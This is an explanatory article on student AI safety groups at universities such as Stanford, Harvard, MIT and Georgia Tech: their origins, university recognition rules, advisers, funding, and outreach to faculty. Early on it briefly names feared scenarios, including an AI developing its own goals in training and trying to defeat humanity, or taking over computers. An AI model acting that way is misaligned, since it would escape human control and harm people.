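# Student AI safety groups and their relations with machine learning faculty and campus AI ethics communities

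## What student AI safety groups are and whom they deal with on campus

A student AI safety group is a student-run university organisation that teaches, researches or promotes work on reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Nearly all are only a few years old. Members typically take a short reading course, discuss papers and hear outside speakers, and they sometimes do research together. The organisers, who are students or recent graduates, hope some members will go on to work on AI safety professionally. Many groups rely on funding from outside the university, and a major source is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

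Student AI safety groups have rather different interests. In *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, the nonprofit Kairos, which gives organisers money and mentors, invites applications from people who run or plan to found groups on technical safety, AI policy, AI security or AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests of their own that deserve protection).

### The vocabulary

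AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Student groups focus mostly on catastrophes, though the definition also covers harms such as a mortgage algorithm that discriminates by race. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard warns of people using AI to design more potent chemical or biological weapons, of societies delegating so many decisions to machines that humans lose control, and of an AI that develops its own goals in training and tries to defeat humanity. The worst of these outcomes fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

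AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Students sometimes use the term more broadly. Gabriel Mukobi, who set up Stanford's group, used it for everything that directly reduces existential risk from AI, including governance and strategy, because the university already had a Stanford Center for AI Safety and he wanted to distinguish the new group by its focus on catastrophe. A club with "alignment" in its name may well run a policy reading group.

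Several student AI safety groups grew out of campus clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Some people in EA are longtermists, who hold that protecting people who will live in the far future is a moral priority. Tiku (2023) attributed a harsher version of this view to the movement's "extreme practitioners" in a Washington Post report, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. In that version, people who may live millions of years from now take priority over present-day suffering. People can worry about AI without holding either view, for example because they expect dangerous systems within their own lifetime. Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who helped create a class on human extinction, told Tiku that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

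The AI ethics community consists of researchers and students who study bias, surveillance, labour, accountability and power in AI. It includes people who work on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat different groups of people justly. The community typically focuses on harms that have already happened, such as companies training models on artists' work without paying for it.

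### What happens in a term

Groups recruit at the start of term, usually with free food. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, advertised an interest meeting with dinner for 26 August 2026 and set a 6 September deadline for its introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. Mukobi had outlined a similar event for Stanford four years earlier. It would last an hour and include free food and books, a talk of about twenty minutes, a discussion, and a sign-up form for a reading group. He wanted all of this done in roughly the first two weeks, before students filled their calendars with other commitments.

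Most groups' programmes centre on an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that is usually unpaid and carries no academic credit. Stanford's group was an early exception, as its student-led seminar in autumn 2022 counted for credit, according to Tiku. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 guide that pools the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, gives the fullest description of these courses. The organisers tentatively put the best length at around seven weeks, and most thought that existing curricula from BlueDot, an outside course provider, made a strong base. By nine to two, they favoured doing the reading during sessions, because many participants don't do it at home. They favoured accepting fewer than half of applicants by the same margin. Yale's fellowship is similar. In September 2025, Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and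 classrooms* reported an eight-week course with 25 places and far more applicants, alongside paper-reading groups and dinners. A separate AI policy group at Yale took on more than 40 fellows that autumn.

Students who finish the course and stay interested move on to smaller activities: paper discussions, coworking sessions, retreats, and socials every week or two. Groups also invite speakers. All the organisers polled for the 2024 guide agreed that good talks and panels improve a group's standing on campus, but they split six to four on whether talks bring in recruits at the start of a semester.

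The groups' practices vary most in research. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that members of Harvard's group were working on ways to detect anomalous behaviour by AI systems and to locate the components inside a system that produce a given behaviour. But *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organisers had mixed success at best with research run inside the group. Some argued that a club without skilled graduate students has no particular advantage in teaching research, and the organisers generally preferred to send members to outside programmes such as SPAR, a part-time remote scheme, now under Kairos, that pairs beginners with experienced researchers.

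These activities rest on a theory of how students enter AI safety careers. Mukobi drew it as a tree, with a wide pool of students as the soil, reading groups as the roots that select from it, training as the trunk, and professional contacts as the branches. He estimated that an organiser with ten hours a week could look after 16 students in reading groups and five committed members. His main measure of success was the number of students who took up AI alignment work and would not have done so otherwise, which is hard for a club to know. Groups report simpler numbers. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026), in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, count more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles that year, and call it an outlier. A group at the University of British Columbia had about 50 participants and a leadership team of 12 in its first academic year, according to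 its organisers in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*.

Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey of people at AI labs and AI risk organisations, along with some promising newcomers. Asked without prompting for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% named university groups. Many of them were presumably thinking of effective altruism clubs, since student groups devoted to AI safety were so new in 2023. The foundation ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

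### Stanford and Harvard, 2022

Stanford's group began inside such a club, Stanford Effective Altruism, which over the year before the split had been giving more and more of its time to AI through guest speakers at its Monday dinners, retreats and a reading group. Mukobi gives two main reasons why the organisers separated the AI work. First, the club was missing suitable students. Emails advertising an AI speaker drew people the organisers had never met, some of whom had heard of the club's introductory EA fellowship and chosen not to apply. Second, some existing members felt at times that the club had become only about AI and left no space for other causes. He adds that even committed members could read enough to decide that AI was the most pressing problem and still have no idea how to get the skills to work on it, which a new name alone would not fix.

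In spring 2022 the organisers split Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) off from the EA club. The two clubs stayed close. The EA club would send interested students to SAIA, which would still look for some altruism and sense of responsibility in the people it trained. Mukobi, who had himself come in through the EA club when his main concern was animal welfare, argued that alignment work does not require an EA mindset and that EA put off some good candidates. He wanted to reach them "without the direct EA association". Tiku noted that his recruiting email of September 2022 mentioned neither EA nor longtermism. Readers could see this as concealment or as an accurate description of a club that did not require anyone to hold those views. The email did mention the stakes, including "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment".

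This account comes from one founder, writing for sympathetic readers who he hoped would copy the plan. He is candid about motives, which makes the account useful, but it is weaker evidence of what the group later did. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note saying that practice had diverged significantly from some of the plans. According to Tiku, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions by about then.

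The Harvard AI Safety Team, now called the AI Safety Student Team, also dates from spring 2022. Its founder, the undergraduate Alexander Davies, told The Harvard Crimson that he had started doing machine learning research and come across arguments that increasingly powerful systems might pose serious risks to humanity. He wanted "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had". Within a year the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 more students in its fellowship. Mukobi credited much of his plan for the Stanford group to Davies and to Michael Chen, an organiser at Georgia Tech's EA club.

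Organisers disagreed about how closely their groups should associate with EA. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports a vote at a 2024 workshop on whether it was fine to co-host socials or coworking sessions with the campus EA club, with nine against and three and a half in favour. Some feared that each club would put off the other's members, or that EA's reputation would affect how people saw the AI safety group. Others pointed to the clubs' shared organisers and motivation. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events.

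### How many groups there are

In July 2023 Tiku reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half. The same article mentions "dozens" of AI safety clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped support, so the total depended on what one counted. A year later *AI Safety University Organizing* put the figure at roughly 70.

The best current count dates from July 2026 and covers only the United States. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* reports that 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group. Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who have each founded a group, lead the initiative, and Kairos funds it. Their job is to find students who will start groups where none exist, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. They also rely heavily on evidence about careers. They cite a 2023 survey,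 apparently Coefficient Giving's, as showing that university groups were the single most common career influence, but the foundation reported only that they were the most common among the programmes it was funding. Still, they compiled the list behind the count by hand, and anyone can check the universities they name as lacking a group. The count leaves out less prominent US universities. In a reply to a reader, the initiative said it had started with the United States because it had limited capacity and was familiar with US campuses.

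Only indirect figures are available for the rest of the world. Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. By September 2026, Kairos (2026) reported supporting over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 earlier in the programme. These figures count individual organisers, some of whom share a group or are still planning one.

Groups also disappear. New York University had a group, according to Tiku's 2023 article, but in 2026 it was on the initiative's list of universities without one. The University of Pennsylvania was also on the list, and within weeks a student there published *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn* (2026). Organisers graduate, and those polled in 2024 called succession a significant challenge. The total number of groups ever launched will therefore be higher than the number now meeting.

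### Whom the groups deal with

The Penn student's appeal lists institutional support for AI on campus, dozens of people with relevant technical expertise, and an active community from which to recruit. Most organisers need similar resources, and different people control them.

Administrators grant recognition to student organisations that register with the university, which gives them certain privileges and subjects them to university rules. For example, some universities restrict mailing lists, which organisers consider one of their best recruiting tools. Recognition does not amount to endorsement. The University of Washington's *Student organizations* page lists AI Alignment at the University of Washington beside an "Anti-AI AI Club", and the University of Toronto lists its safety group with the group's own description of its aims.

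The groups want mentoring and credibility from professors. Professors can supervise projects that undergraduates cannot, and strangers are more likely to open an email with a professor's name on it. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on the guide *AI Safety University Organizing*, described a faculty member who sent out the group's invitations, vouched for it and attended most of its sessions. The guide's contributors were very confident that most large groups do too little to reach faculty. The founders of Stanford's group at first held back from seeking the support of AI professors who did not share their concerns.

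Student AI safety groups recruit machine learning students, whose technical skill they need to do useful research. Some groups limit their introductory course to students in their third year or above who have taken a machine learning class. Graduate students are harder to recruit. Organisers advise offering them a reading group to lead or a project to mentor, since a beginner's course has little to teach them. All the organisers polled in 2024 also favoured working with the general AI club on campus, for example by proposing a safety paper to its reading group.

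The groups acknowledge that students recruited from this pool may use what they learn to build more powerful models instead of working on safety. Mukobi answered that a group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many of these researchers as safety researchers, because one more person adds far more to a small field than to a crowded one. This argument assumes that additional safety work is useful and does not speed up the rest of the industry. A reader of the Kairos announcement asked whether training equal numbers of both kinds of researcher slows AI progress or speeds it up.

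AI ethics groups may be allies or critics. Organisers at the 2024 workshop backed collaboration with a campus ethics club by eight votes to half a vote, but cautioned that a joint introductory course could dilute the safety group's focus. Relations between the wider communities are less friendly. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked", meaning that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, and that both it and the speculative dangers stem from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended.

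The field includes more than these two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an NPR guide to the factions, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Students and professors often arrive without belonging to any of them. One regular at the Buenos Aires sessions was a physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in her own research.

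## How a group gains official recognition and a faculty adviser

A student AI safety group applies for recognition in much the same way as any other student club. The founders write a constitution, find about ten members and apply to the office or committee that recognises clubs. AI safety groups have more reason than most clubs to care whether the rules require a faculty or staff adviser and how much money and help they may take from outside the university.

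### Applying at Georgia Tech, Harvard, MIT and Stanford

Georgia Tech mostly checks paperwork. Under its policy, last revised in August 2026, founders need ten students, a constitution, two elected officers and an adviser, and at least one student has to attend a training session. While they wait for a decision, they may book rooms only for information meetings to recruit members. Staff have ten business days to check that the application is complete and send it to a faculty senate committee, which then has fifteen to approve the constitution or ask for changes. Neither the staff nor the committee may consider the group's mission or beliefs, so founders don't have to persuade them that advanced AI is dangerous. Once approved, the club must re-register every spring and keep at least five students on its roster. The university suspends clubs that miss the deadline, and a club suspended for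 more than a year has to apply from scratch.

Harvard takes applications only once a year. According to Harvard College's *New Org Application and Review Process*, the 2025–26 application opened in the second week of the autumn semester, and the deadline is usually at the end of September. Founders needed a constitution, a mission statement of one to three sentences, a roster of at least ten members and an adviser. A committee of staff and student-government representatives reviewed the applications, officers of successful groups attended a training series, and the Committee on Student Life granted recognition in December for the spring term. A group that forms in October therefore waits more than a year for recognition. Staff have had more say in these decisions since 2024. In Hung and Lippit's Harvard Crimson report, *Dean of Students Office to Play Larger Role*, an assistant dean said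 that an undergraduate advisory committee on recognition had fallen apart because its members didn't turn up.

MIT and Stanford also judge whether a proposed club is worth having. At MIT, the student board of the Association of Student Activities decides. The association's *Operating Guidelines* (2026) require a club to have at least ten MIT students, who must make up at least half of its active members. MIT's older *Recognition Criteria* page still gives the minimum as five members. Founders submit a constitution and, according to MIT's *Recognized Student Organizations*, a draft budget. The board considers how widely the club would appeal, whether it would outlast its founders and how it differs from existing clubs. Approval takes a two-thirds vote. Founders can apply in October or March, and if the board rejects their club, they have two weeks to submit an appeal of no more than 600 words.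 Recognised clubs re-register every year.

Stanford has the most demanding process of the four, described in the Stanford Office of Student Engagement's *Application Process & Additional Information*. Ten founding members must sign the application, and none of them may be about to graduate that spring. A committee of student leaders and staff decides whether to approve the group. Founders who are turned down may appeal, or reapply the following year. Those who are approved then write a constitution, send officers to training and open an account with the student government, after which the club spends a year on probation. Clubs re-register annually and elect at least three officers. Before approval, founders may not use the Stanford name, hold public meetings or raise money. A welcome event like the one Mukobi planned would break these rules if held before the group gained recognition.

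Stanford already has close to 700 recognised groups, and its *Criteria for Approval* require a new one to meet a need that no existing group or department meets. This could be difficult for an AI safety group on a campus with a general AI club, an EA club and an AI safety research centre, because the founders would have to explain why their reading group could not be part of one of these. For the EA club, at least, they could give the reasons Stanford's organisers had for splitting from theirs.

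Stanford also tells founders to avoid names that might be confused with those of existing groups or programmes. "Stanford AI Alignment" fits fairly well, since the word "alignment" sets it apart from the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Georgia Tech, which doesn't want clubs to appear to speak for it, accepts names of the form "AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech" but not "Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative". Khire and colleagues used the second form in the title of their retrospective.

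The rules, club listings and news reports cited here include no case of a university refusing or delaying recognition of an AI safety group, or disputing its name. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because official directories list only the clubs that succeeded. UC San Diego and George Mason University each list a recognised group with a named adviser; George Mason's is the *AI Safety and Governance Club*. Recognition doesn't prove that a group is active. The University of Arizona's page for *The Safety, Alignment, Future, & Ethics of AI club* showed no events and five members, the university's minimum for a new club.

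### What an adviser does

The four universities disagree about whether a club needs an adviser at all.

| University | Does a club need an adviser? | Who may serve | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Yes | A full-time salaried employee of the university or its alumni association, with a supervisor's approval each year | Completes annual training, meets the club's head at least twice a year, goes over university policies with the club and reports violations |
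| Harvard College | Yes | A full-time member of the faculty or staff | Gives advice, helps to resolve problems and helps new leaders take over |
| Stanford Office of Student Engagement | Sometimes, depending on how complex the club's activities are | A member of the faculty or staff, where Stanford requires one | Helps to oversee the club and advises it regularly |
| MIT Association of Student Activities | No | Staff, faculty, alumni and other affiliates | Whatever the club and adviser arrange |

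An adviser does not have to be a professor. At Georgia Tech and Harvard an administrator can serve, and Georgia Tech may assign a student-affairs employee to a group that cannot find an adviser. A shortage of sympathetic computer scientists should not stop an AI safety group from registering at any of these universities, though it may well hold the group back in other ways.

An adviser who signs the form takes on a modest administrative role. At Georgia Tech, advisers have no vote in the club, and their role is mainly to help it follow procedures and to stay informed about its activities. They may not sign contracts on the university's behalf, and they must tell the university if they learn that the club is breaking the law or university policy. These duties do not require an adviser to agree that AI could cause human extinction, or to check the methods of a member's research project. Georgia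 Tech also states that registering a club does not mean endorsing it. Organisers who present the adviser's name as proof of faculty support are therefore claiming too much, as are critics who blame the adviser for the group's opinions.

Harvard College's *Advisor Roles and Responsibilities* encourages a closer relationship. It recommends an adviser with a personal interest or professional expertise in the club's subject, and suggests at least one check-in per semester beyond the annual signature. The club and adviser decide together how involved the adviser will be and whether he or she attends meetings. An adviser might therefore guide the club intellectually or only meet the officers twice a year, and an outsider could not tell which from the form.

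Faculty who endorse a group can do so publicly. Tom Conte, an associate dean at Georgia Tech's College of Computing, told the university's news service in April 2026 that the AI Safety Initiative "has Georgia Tech at the forefront" of the debate over whether companies are developing AI responsibly. A sceptical student would learn far more from this than from an adviser's signature. Professors can go further and supervise individual students' research, whether or not the students' club has registered.

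### What a recognised club may and may not do

Recognition gives a club practical help that is hard to replace. MIT's recognised clubs may use the MIT name, book classrooms, hold a university account, apply for office space and appear in the university's club directory, and they get priority for booths at its activities fairs. The Association of Student Activities does not include access to student mailing lists among these rights. An opinion writer in The Harvard Crimson argued in May 2025 that Harvard uses recognition to limit who can speak and organise, and wanted all students to have access to campus spaces. The article mentions three unrecognised political groups that had held events in Harvard buildings the previous autumn. An AI safety group could probably start without recognition, but running a weekly course for dozens of students would be harder.

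Universities also restrict who can belong. Georgia Tech limits membership to its own students. Stanford lets outsiders take part in activities but not become members or leaders, and the Stanford Office of Student Engagement's *Non-Student Framework* requires those who take part regularly to register and pass a background check. MIT lets outsiders join as long as MIT students make up at least half of the active membership and serve as president and treasurer. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes the group as MIT-recognised and invites applications from independent researchers and students at other universities, provided they live in the Boston area.

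The group also selects its members, which may be harder to do elsewhere. Applicants must have completed its introductory course or have equivalent experience, and its executive board considers each application individually. MIT requires clubs to make everyone in the MIT community eligible for membership, and a club can presumably comply by letting everyone apply. Stanford's rule is stricter and requires clubs to accept any enrolled student in good standing. A Stanford group could still limit places on a reading course, as long as membership did not depend on taking it.

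Stanford's fundraising rules would affect an AI safety group more than its other rules. The university won't approve a club whose budget depends on significant off-campus fundraising, and it bars new clubs from raising any outside money in their first year. After that, according to the Stanford Office of Student Engagement's *Off-Campus Fundraising Limits and Guidelines*, a club may take up to $3,000 a year from each corporation with the university's advance approval. Long-standing clubs with very large budgets can get permission to exceed that limit. Stanford rules out most foundation grants, but it can make an exception for nonprofits that routinely fund student groups, provided they treat the money as an ordinary charitable gift and don't require a principal investigator, the academic who takes responsibility for a research grant. A nonprofit that funds AI safety groups on many campuses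 might qualify.

These limits apply to money that a club raises, but may not cover a stipend that a nonprofit such as Kairos pays directly to a student organiser. If they don't, an outside body could pay a student to run a club that has a tiny official budget, and the university would learn little from the club's accounts about who funds its work. People disagree about whether funders gain influence this way.

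MIT, by contrast, expects some clubs to rely on outside money. It calls them "unfunded", meaning that the student government is not their main funder, but alumni, companies and other outside parties may support them. MIT owns everything a club buys, so a group that spent a grant on computers could not keep them if it lost recognition.

The universities also differ in how closely they oversee clubs' bank accounts. Stanford's Office of Student Engagement requires outside contributions to go into the club's student-government account. Harvard offices can view transactions in clubs' accounts at the university's credit union, according to the credit union's *Student Organizations Liaisons* page. Georgia Tech lets clubs keep an off-campus account, but they may not put university funds in it or use the university's tax number.

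A club can hire outsiders, but this involves more paperwork. A Stanford club may pay a visiting instructor up to $10,000 for short-term work. If it expects to pay more than that in a year, it needs approval and the instructor goes on the university payroll. The $10,000 limit would cover a weekend workshop, but the club would need special permission to hire a full-time director.

### Institute groups and outside organisations

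Stanford students who want to study AI together can avoid most of this by joining a university-run programme. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) supports small teams of students and postdoctoral researchers, which it calls affinity groups. Applicants choose a topic, find two student leaders from different disciplines and recruit one faculty mentor, according to Stanford HAI's *Student Affinity Groups*. Groups don't need a ten-person roster, and some in 2025–26 listed only two students. Each group gets up to $1,000 for the academic year for things like lunches, speakers and books. It reports on its work in the spring and must reapply to continue.

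HAI publishes the name and department of each group's faculty sponsor, so the connection to a professor is more visible than in most clubs. But HAI also tells students that faculty don't have to make a formal time commitment. A sponsor agrees to be publicly associated with a particular topic, which is more than Georgia Tech asks of an adviser, but may do little else.

The programme is open to topics that interest AI safety groups. One group in 2025–26 studied global AI governance, including both "short-term harms and long-term risks", and had a sponsor from the communication department. Another studied "cognitive security", or how to protect people's judgement from manipulation by AI and brain–computer interfaces. Its members wrote a paper and organised 11 seminars that drew over 300 people in total, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Student Affinity Groups Take On Society's Emerging Questions*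 (2026). The programme had only 59 participants in 13 groups that year. An affinity group suits a few students who want to work on one question, but would be a poor fit for a group that hopes to teach a hundred beginners and place some of them in AI safety jobs.

Registered clubs at Georgia Tech used to be able to gain an intermediate "departmental" status. A university unit provided the club with an adviser and sometimes space, and both sides signed a written agreement that they reviewed every year. The university abolished this status in August 2026.

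A third possibility is for an outside organisation to serve students directly. It can raise money and hire staff without applying to a student-activities office, and it can admit people from any university. But it lacks the university's name and rooms, and a club cannot simply lend it these. Stanford bans "fronting", in which a student group books space or plans an event to give an outside business or nonprofit access to the campus. A recognised Stanford club also cannot be a tax-exempt nonprofit that current students founded or lead, so organisers cannot incorporate their club and keep its recognition.

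A club and an outside organisation can work together, as they do at MIT. MIT AI Alignment runs its reading course during term in its own office, with dinner provided. Outside term, it partners with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to host a machine learning bootcamp with experienced teaching assistants. A similar partnership at Stanford would need more care, because students would have to plan and advertise any campus event themselves.

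## How groups approach professors, courses and research centres

Student AI safety groups need academics to supervise research, add courses to the catalogue and open research centres, but they have sought this support in very different ways. Stanford's founders planned to leave sceptical AI professors alone until the group had something to show them. Georgia Tech's organisers met with professors, including some who thought the group's scenarios were ridiculous.

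### Stanford's plan to wait

In his 2022 plan for Stanford AI Alignment, Mukobi wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", apparently meaning those who did not think AI alignment was worth working on. He saw "reputational hazards" in building a public community around alignment among people who dismissed it. The group would wait until it had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until there was less of a divide between researchers who work on alignment and those who make AI systems more capable. The one exception was that organisers could still ask these professors for a moment at the start of a class to advertise the group.

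Mukobi counted AI professors' opinion of the group among his measures of success. He expected to earn their good opinion through papers at mainstream machine learning conferences, prizes in open research competitions and graduates with good jobs at alignment organisations. Until then, he hoped to give the group some standing by making it part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a research programme that Luby runs with Paul Edwards, a scholar of technology and climate science, or even of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. One attraction of the center was that it was the first Google result for "AI safety".

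He seems to have got the first of these, at least in part. By July 2023 the Existential Risks Initiative was sponsoring a student AI safety group, according to Tiku. Tiku doesn't name the group but presumably meant Mukobi's. The initiative had started with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded student groups. A sceptical professor could reasonably have given its sponsorship less weight than sponsorship from an older department with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

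Stanford's Center for AI Safety would have been a less natural parent organisation. Its three faculty directors work in computer science and aeronautics, and many of its researchers test whether robots and other autonomous systems behave safely. *Our People*, the centre's directory, lists four graduate students whose topic is navigation on or around the Moon and two whose topic is AI alignment. It doesn't mention a student group, but a list of staff and researchers might leave one out anyway.

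Waiting made some sense for a new club. Professors can stay at a university for decades, while organisers leave after a few years, so a professor could remember a bad meeting long after everyone who arranged it had left. An undergraduate with a year's reading would also struggle to defend a forecast of human extinction to someone who had been building AI systems for decades. The professor might well mention a bad meeting to the machine learning students whom the group wanted to recruit.

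Waiting delays the things the group was waiting for. It wanted papers at machine learning conferences, and AI professors are the obvious people to supervise them. Other groups had already found a demand for mentors. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the two groups paired 20 students with mentors in AI safety and governance research in 2022. A group that talks only to sympathetic professors also misses the best objections to its ideas, and may come to think that the rest of the faculty agrees with it. No student club could do much about the divide between alignment researchers and other AI researchers, so that condition might never have been met.

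Mukobi's exception for class announcements looks like the weakest part of the policy. A professor who agreed to one would hear a short pitch that was written for students and mentioned free food, and then nobody from the group would come back for a proper conversation.

The policy also risked harming the group's reputation. Mukobi had published his plan on a public forum, and Tiku quoted the line about professors in The Washington Post, where Stanford's AI faculty could read that a student group had decided not to approach them.

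Edwards is an example of why agreement is a poor test of who will help. He isn't an AI researcher, so Mukobi's policy did not cover him. He told Tiku that climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, and dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, saying "Not happening". Still, he thought there should be room to study AI safety, helped run the initiative that sponsored the student group, and advised the researcher who created Stanford's introductory course on the subject.

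It is unclear how long the Stanford group kept its distance, because Mukobi did not say in his June 2023 note which of his plans the group had departed from. The case for caution had weakened by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT within months of the plan, and the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had publicly raised concerns about AI. Edwards also reported growing interest among Stanford's faculty.

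### Georgia Tech's search for mentors

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had faculty advisers but still had too few research supervisors. Hao and Mahajan, two of its organisers, recall in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, their account of 2024–25, that "no professors were actively interested in the topic". The Georgia Tech students had helped to build SPAR, the remote mentoring scheme, but it filled up quickly. Only the most involved members, mostly the organisers, were doing research.

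The organisers responded by splitting each supervisor's job between a Georgia Tech professor, who would mentor the project, and an experienced organiser, who would be its research manager. More than 30 people answered their call for student researchers in April 2025, and six projects were running by the summer. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied to the post that student research managers had worked well there too, and that outside mentors were usually still needed but did not have to give much time.

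Professors don't need to be interested in AI risk to take part in this arrangement. Someone who studies neural networks can tell a student that an experiment lacks a proper baseline without having any opinion about human extinction. That probably explains how the organisers found mentors so soon after reporting that no professor was interested.

The research has been slower. A year later, Khire and colleagues described six projects for which organisers had suggested the ideas, formed the teams and served as mentors. They expected only two to produce anything publishable, and both had taken far longer than planned. It is unclear whether these are the six projects from the previous summer, because the two accounts describe the mentoring differently. Khire and colleagues mostly blame a lack of time, among both the participants and the students managing them. Student managers have exams in the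 same weeks as the rest of the team, so adding more professors would not fix this unless they also took over some of the managing.

### A game, a debate and some government paperwork

Senior faculty were harder to reach than potential mentors. One of the few things that drew them was a tabletop exercise in which participants act out how people and institutions might respond as AI advances. The students adapted it from one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and simplified it for faculty and staff who had little technical background or had not followed debates about AI safety. Some professors found the game's conditions ridiculous. The organisers still thought it useful for working with experts in public policy and national security, and planned to develop it further.

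A game suits this audience better than a lecture. A national security expert can argue about how a government would react to a stolen AI model, and knows more about that than anyone else in the room, even while thinking that the events leading up to the theft are absurd. The professor also gives up only one afternoon and promises nothing. For the same reasons, attendance is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, and Hao and Mahajan don't report how many came or what they did afterwards. Georgia Tech seems to have thought the idea respectable enough to publicise. Its April 2026 profile of the group mentioned a war game for faculty at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm, which may have been the same exercise or a later version.

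The group tried several other ways of meeting faculty in 2024–25:

- It answered two federal requests for public comment on AI strategy. About a dozen members spent some three weeks on the writing, and for the first time the group directly involved students and faculty from public policy. The collaboration grew into a governance working group.
- Members told a campus conference on open-source software that companies should not release the weights of the most advanced AI models, the files that let anyone run or modify them. Someone later called the talk "provocative", but the organisers thought most of the audience was surprisingly receptive.
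- They joined a panel on ethical AI at the annual conference of Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science, which draws about 250 people. This led to conversations with faculty.
- They held a forum at the business school, open to the public, with a keynote speaker and a choice of technical and policy workshops. Georgia Tech's own AI website advertised it as the *Spring AI Safety Forum* (2025). The organisers called it the largest AI safety event in Atlanta and said it reached many people who were not undergraduates.

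The federal comments look like the most promising of these, because they gave professors and students a joint writing project with a deadline. The open-source talk was the boldest. Many computer scientists like open models, partly because they can study them, so the students chose to defend an unpopular position to people well able to challenge it. Under Stanford's plan, they would presumably have stayed away.

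By the end of the year, the organisers had decided that it was unhelpful to think of themselves as a "college club". They wanted to redirect some of Georgia Tech's very large resources towards AI safety, which meant dealing with the people who controlled those resources.

### Eight meetings and a proposed centre

In 2025–26 the organisers met one-to-one with about eight professors they had not worked with before. Khire and colleagues say the group's work with faculty that year led to several new research projects, a free conference room for the reading courses and coworking, and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to an AI safety research centre. The dean of the College of Computing gave the centre the go-ahead.

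The room is the least glamorous result, but it may be the best evidence of goodwill, since campus space is scarce and someone had to give it up. It also means that a group running weekly courses doesn't have to find a room every term.

One project is a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Another applies interpretability to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In its profile, Georgia Tech describes similar work on predicting protein structure by Khire and Giri Krishnan, a computing faculty member, and says Khire found the opportunity through connections made in the group. Methods for understanding AlphaFold might help researchers understand more dangerous systems, but a professor could take on such a project purely out of interest in proteins. It is therefore better evidence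 that faculty like working with these students than that they share the group's fears.

In the same retrospective, Khire and colleagues still complain about a lack of faculty who work on AI safety problems, and say that students who finish the introductory course have no obvious next step. The six professors who agreed to contribute to a centre therefore probably specialise in neighbouring subjects and would bring some of their existing work with them. Research centres often start that way, but it is unclear who would lead this one and whether its research would differ much from its members' existing work.

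The centre does not appear to exist yet. In July 2026 the organisers reported promises and permission, but no director, budget or opening date. A professor gives up nothing by making a verbal commitment, and a dean's approval could range from an offer of money to permission to write a proposal. Georgia Tech's profile of the group that April does not mention a planned centre. In October the university's research news site listed artificial intelligence and robotics among its main research areas but did not list AI safety separately, although a new centre might not have appeared there straight away.

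In October 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) put its own investment in AI at more than $575 million, part of a combined commitment with Emory University of over $1 billion. It presented the spending as a way to attract businesses, skilled workers and federal research funding to Atlanta. A safety centre could fit that aim if professors can win grants for it. The students' chances of redirecting even a small part of the money depend on the professors and the dean, who will still be there after the current student organisers graduate.

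Nearly all of this comes from the organisers, who were writing to advise other student groups, or from the university's publicity. None of the eight professors has published an account of the meetings. But the organisers also describe their failures in some detail, which makes the successes they report easier to believe.

### Stanford's course

Professors can also help a group by teaching its subject. At the University of Southern California, AI Safety USC's *Curriculums* advertises a reading group led by graduate students and Professor Willie Neiswanger, where members discuss papers in the hope of finding ideas they can publish at top conferences. Stanford went further and created a regular course.

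In summer 2023, less than a year after the Stanford group's student-led seminar for credit, Edwards told Tiku that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach an alignment class in the computer science department. Edwards said that neither students nor outside experts would teach the class and that it "will be a regular Stanford class".

The fellow was almost certainly Max Lamparth, who finished a doctorate in Munich in August 2023 and then held a post shared between the Existential Risks Initiative, the Center for AI Safety and Stanford's centre for international security. He created CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, and Edwards, Luby and the computer scientist Clark Barrett advised his research and teaching, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* also lists the class under Science, Technology and Society, which Edwards directs. Students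 in autumn 2025 had to attend every class, pass weekly quizzes, review two classmates' work and complete a project worth a third of the grade, according to Stanford's syllabus (2025).

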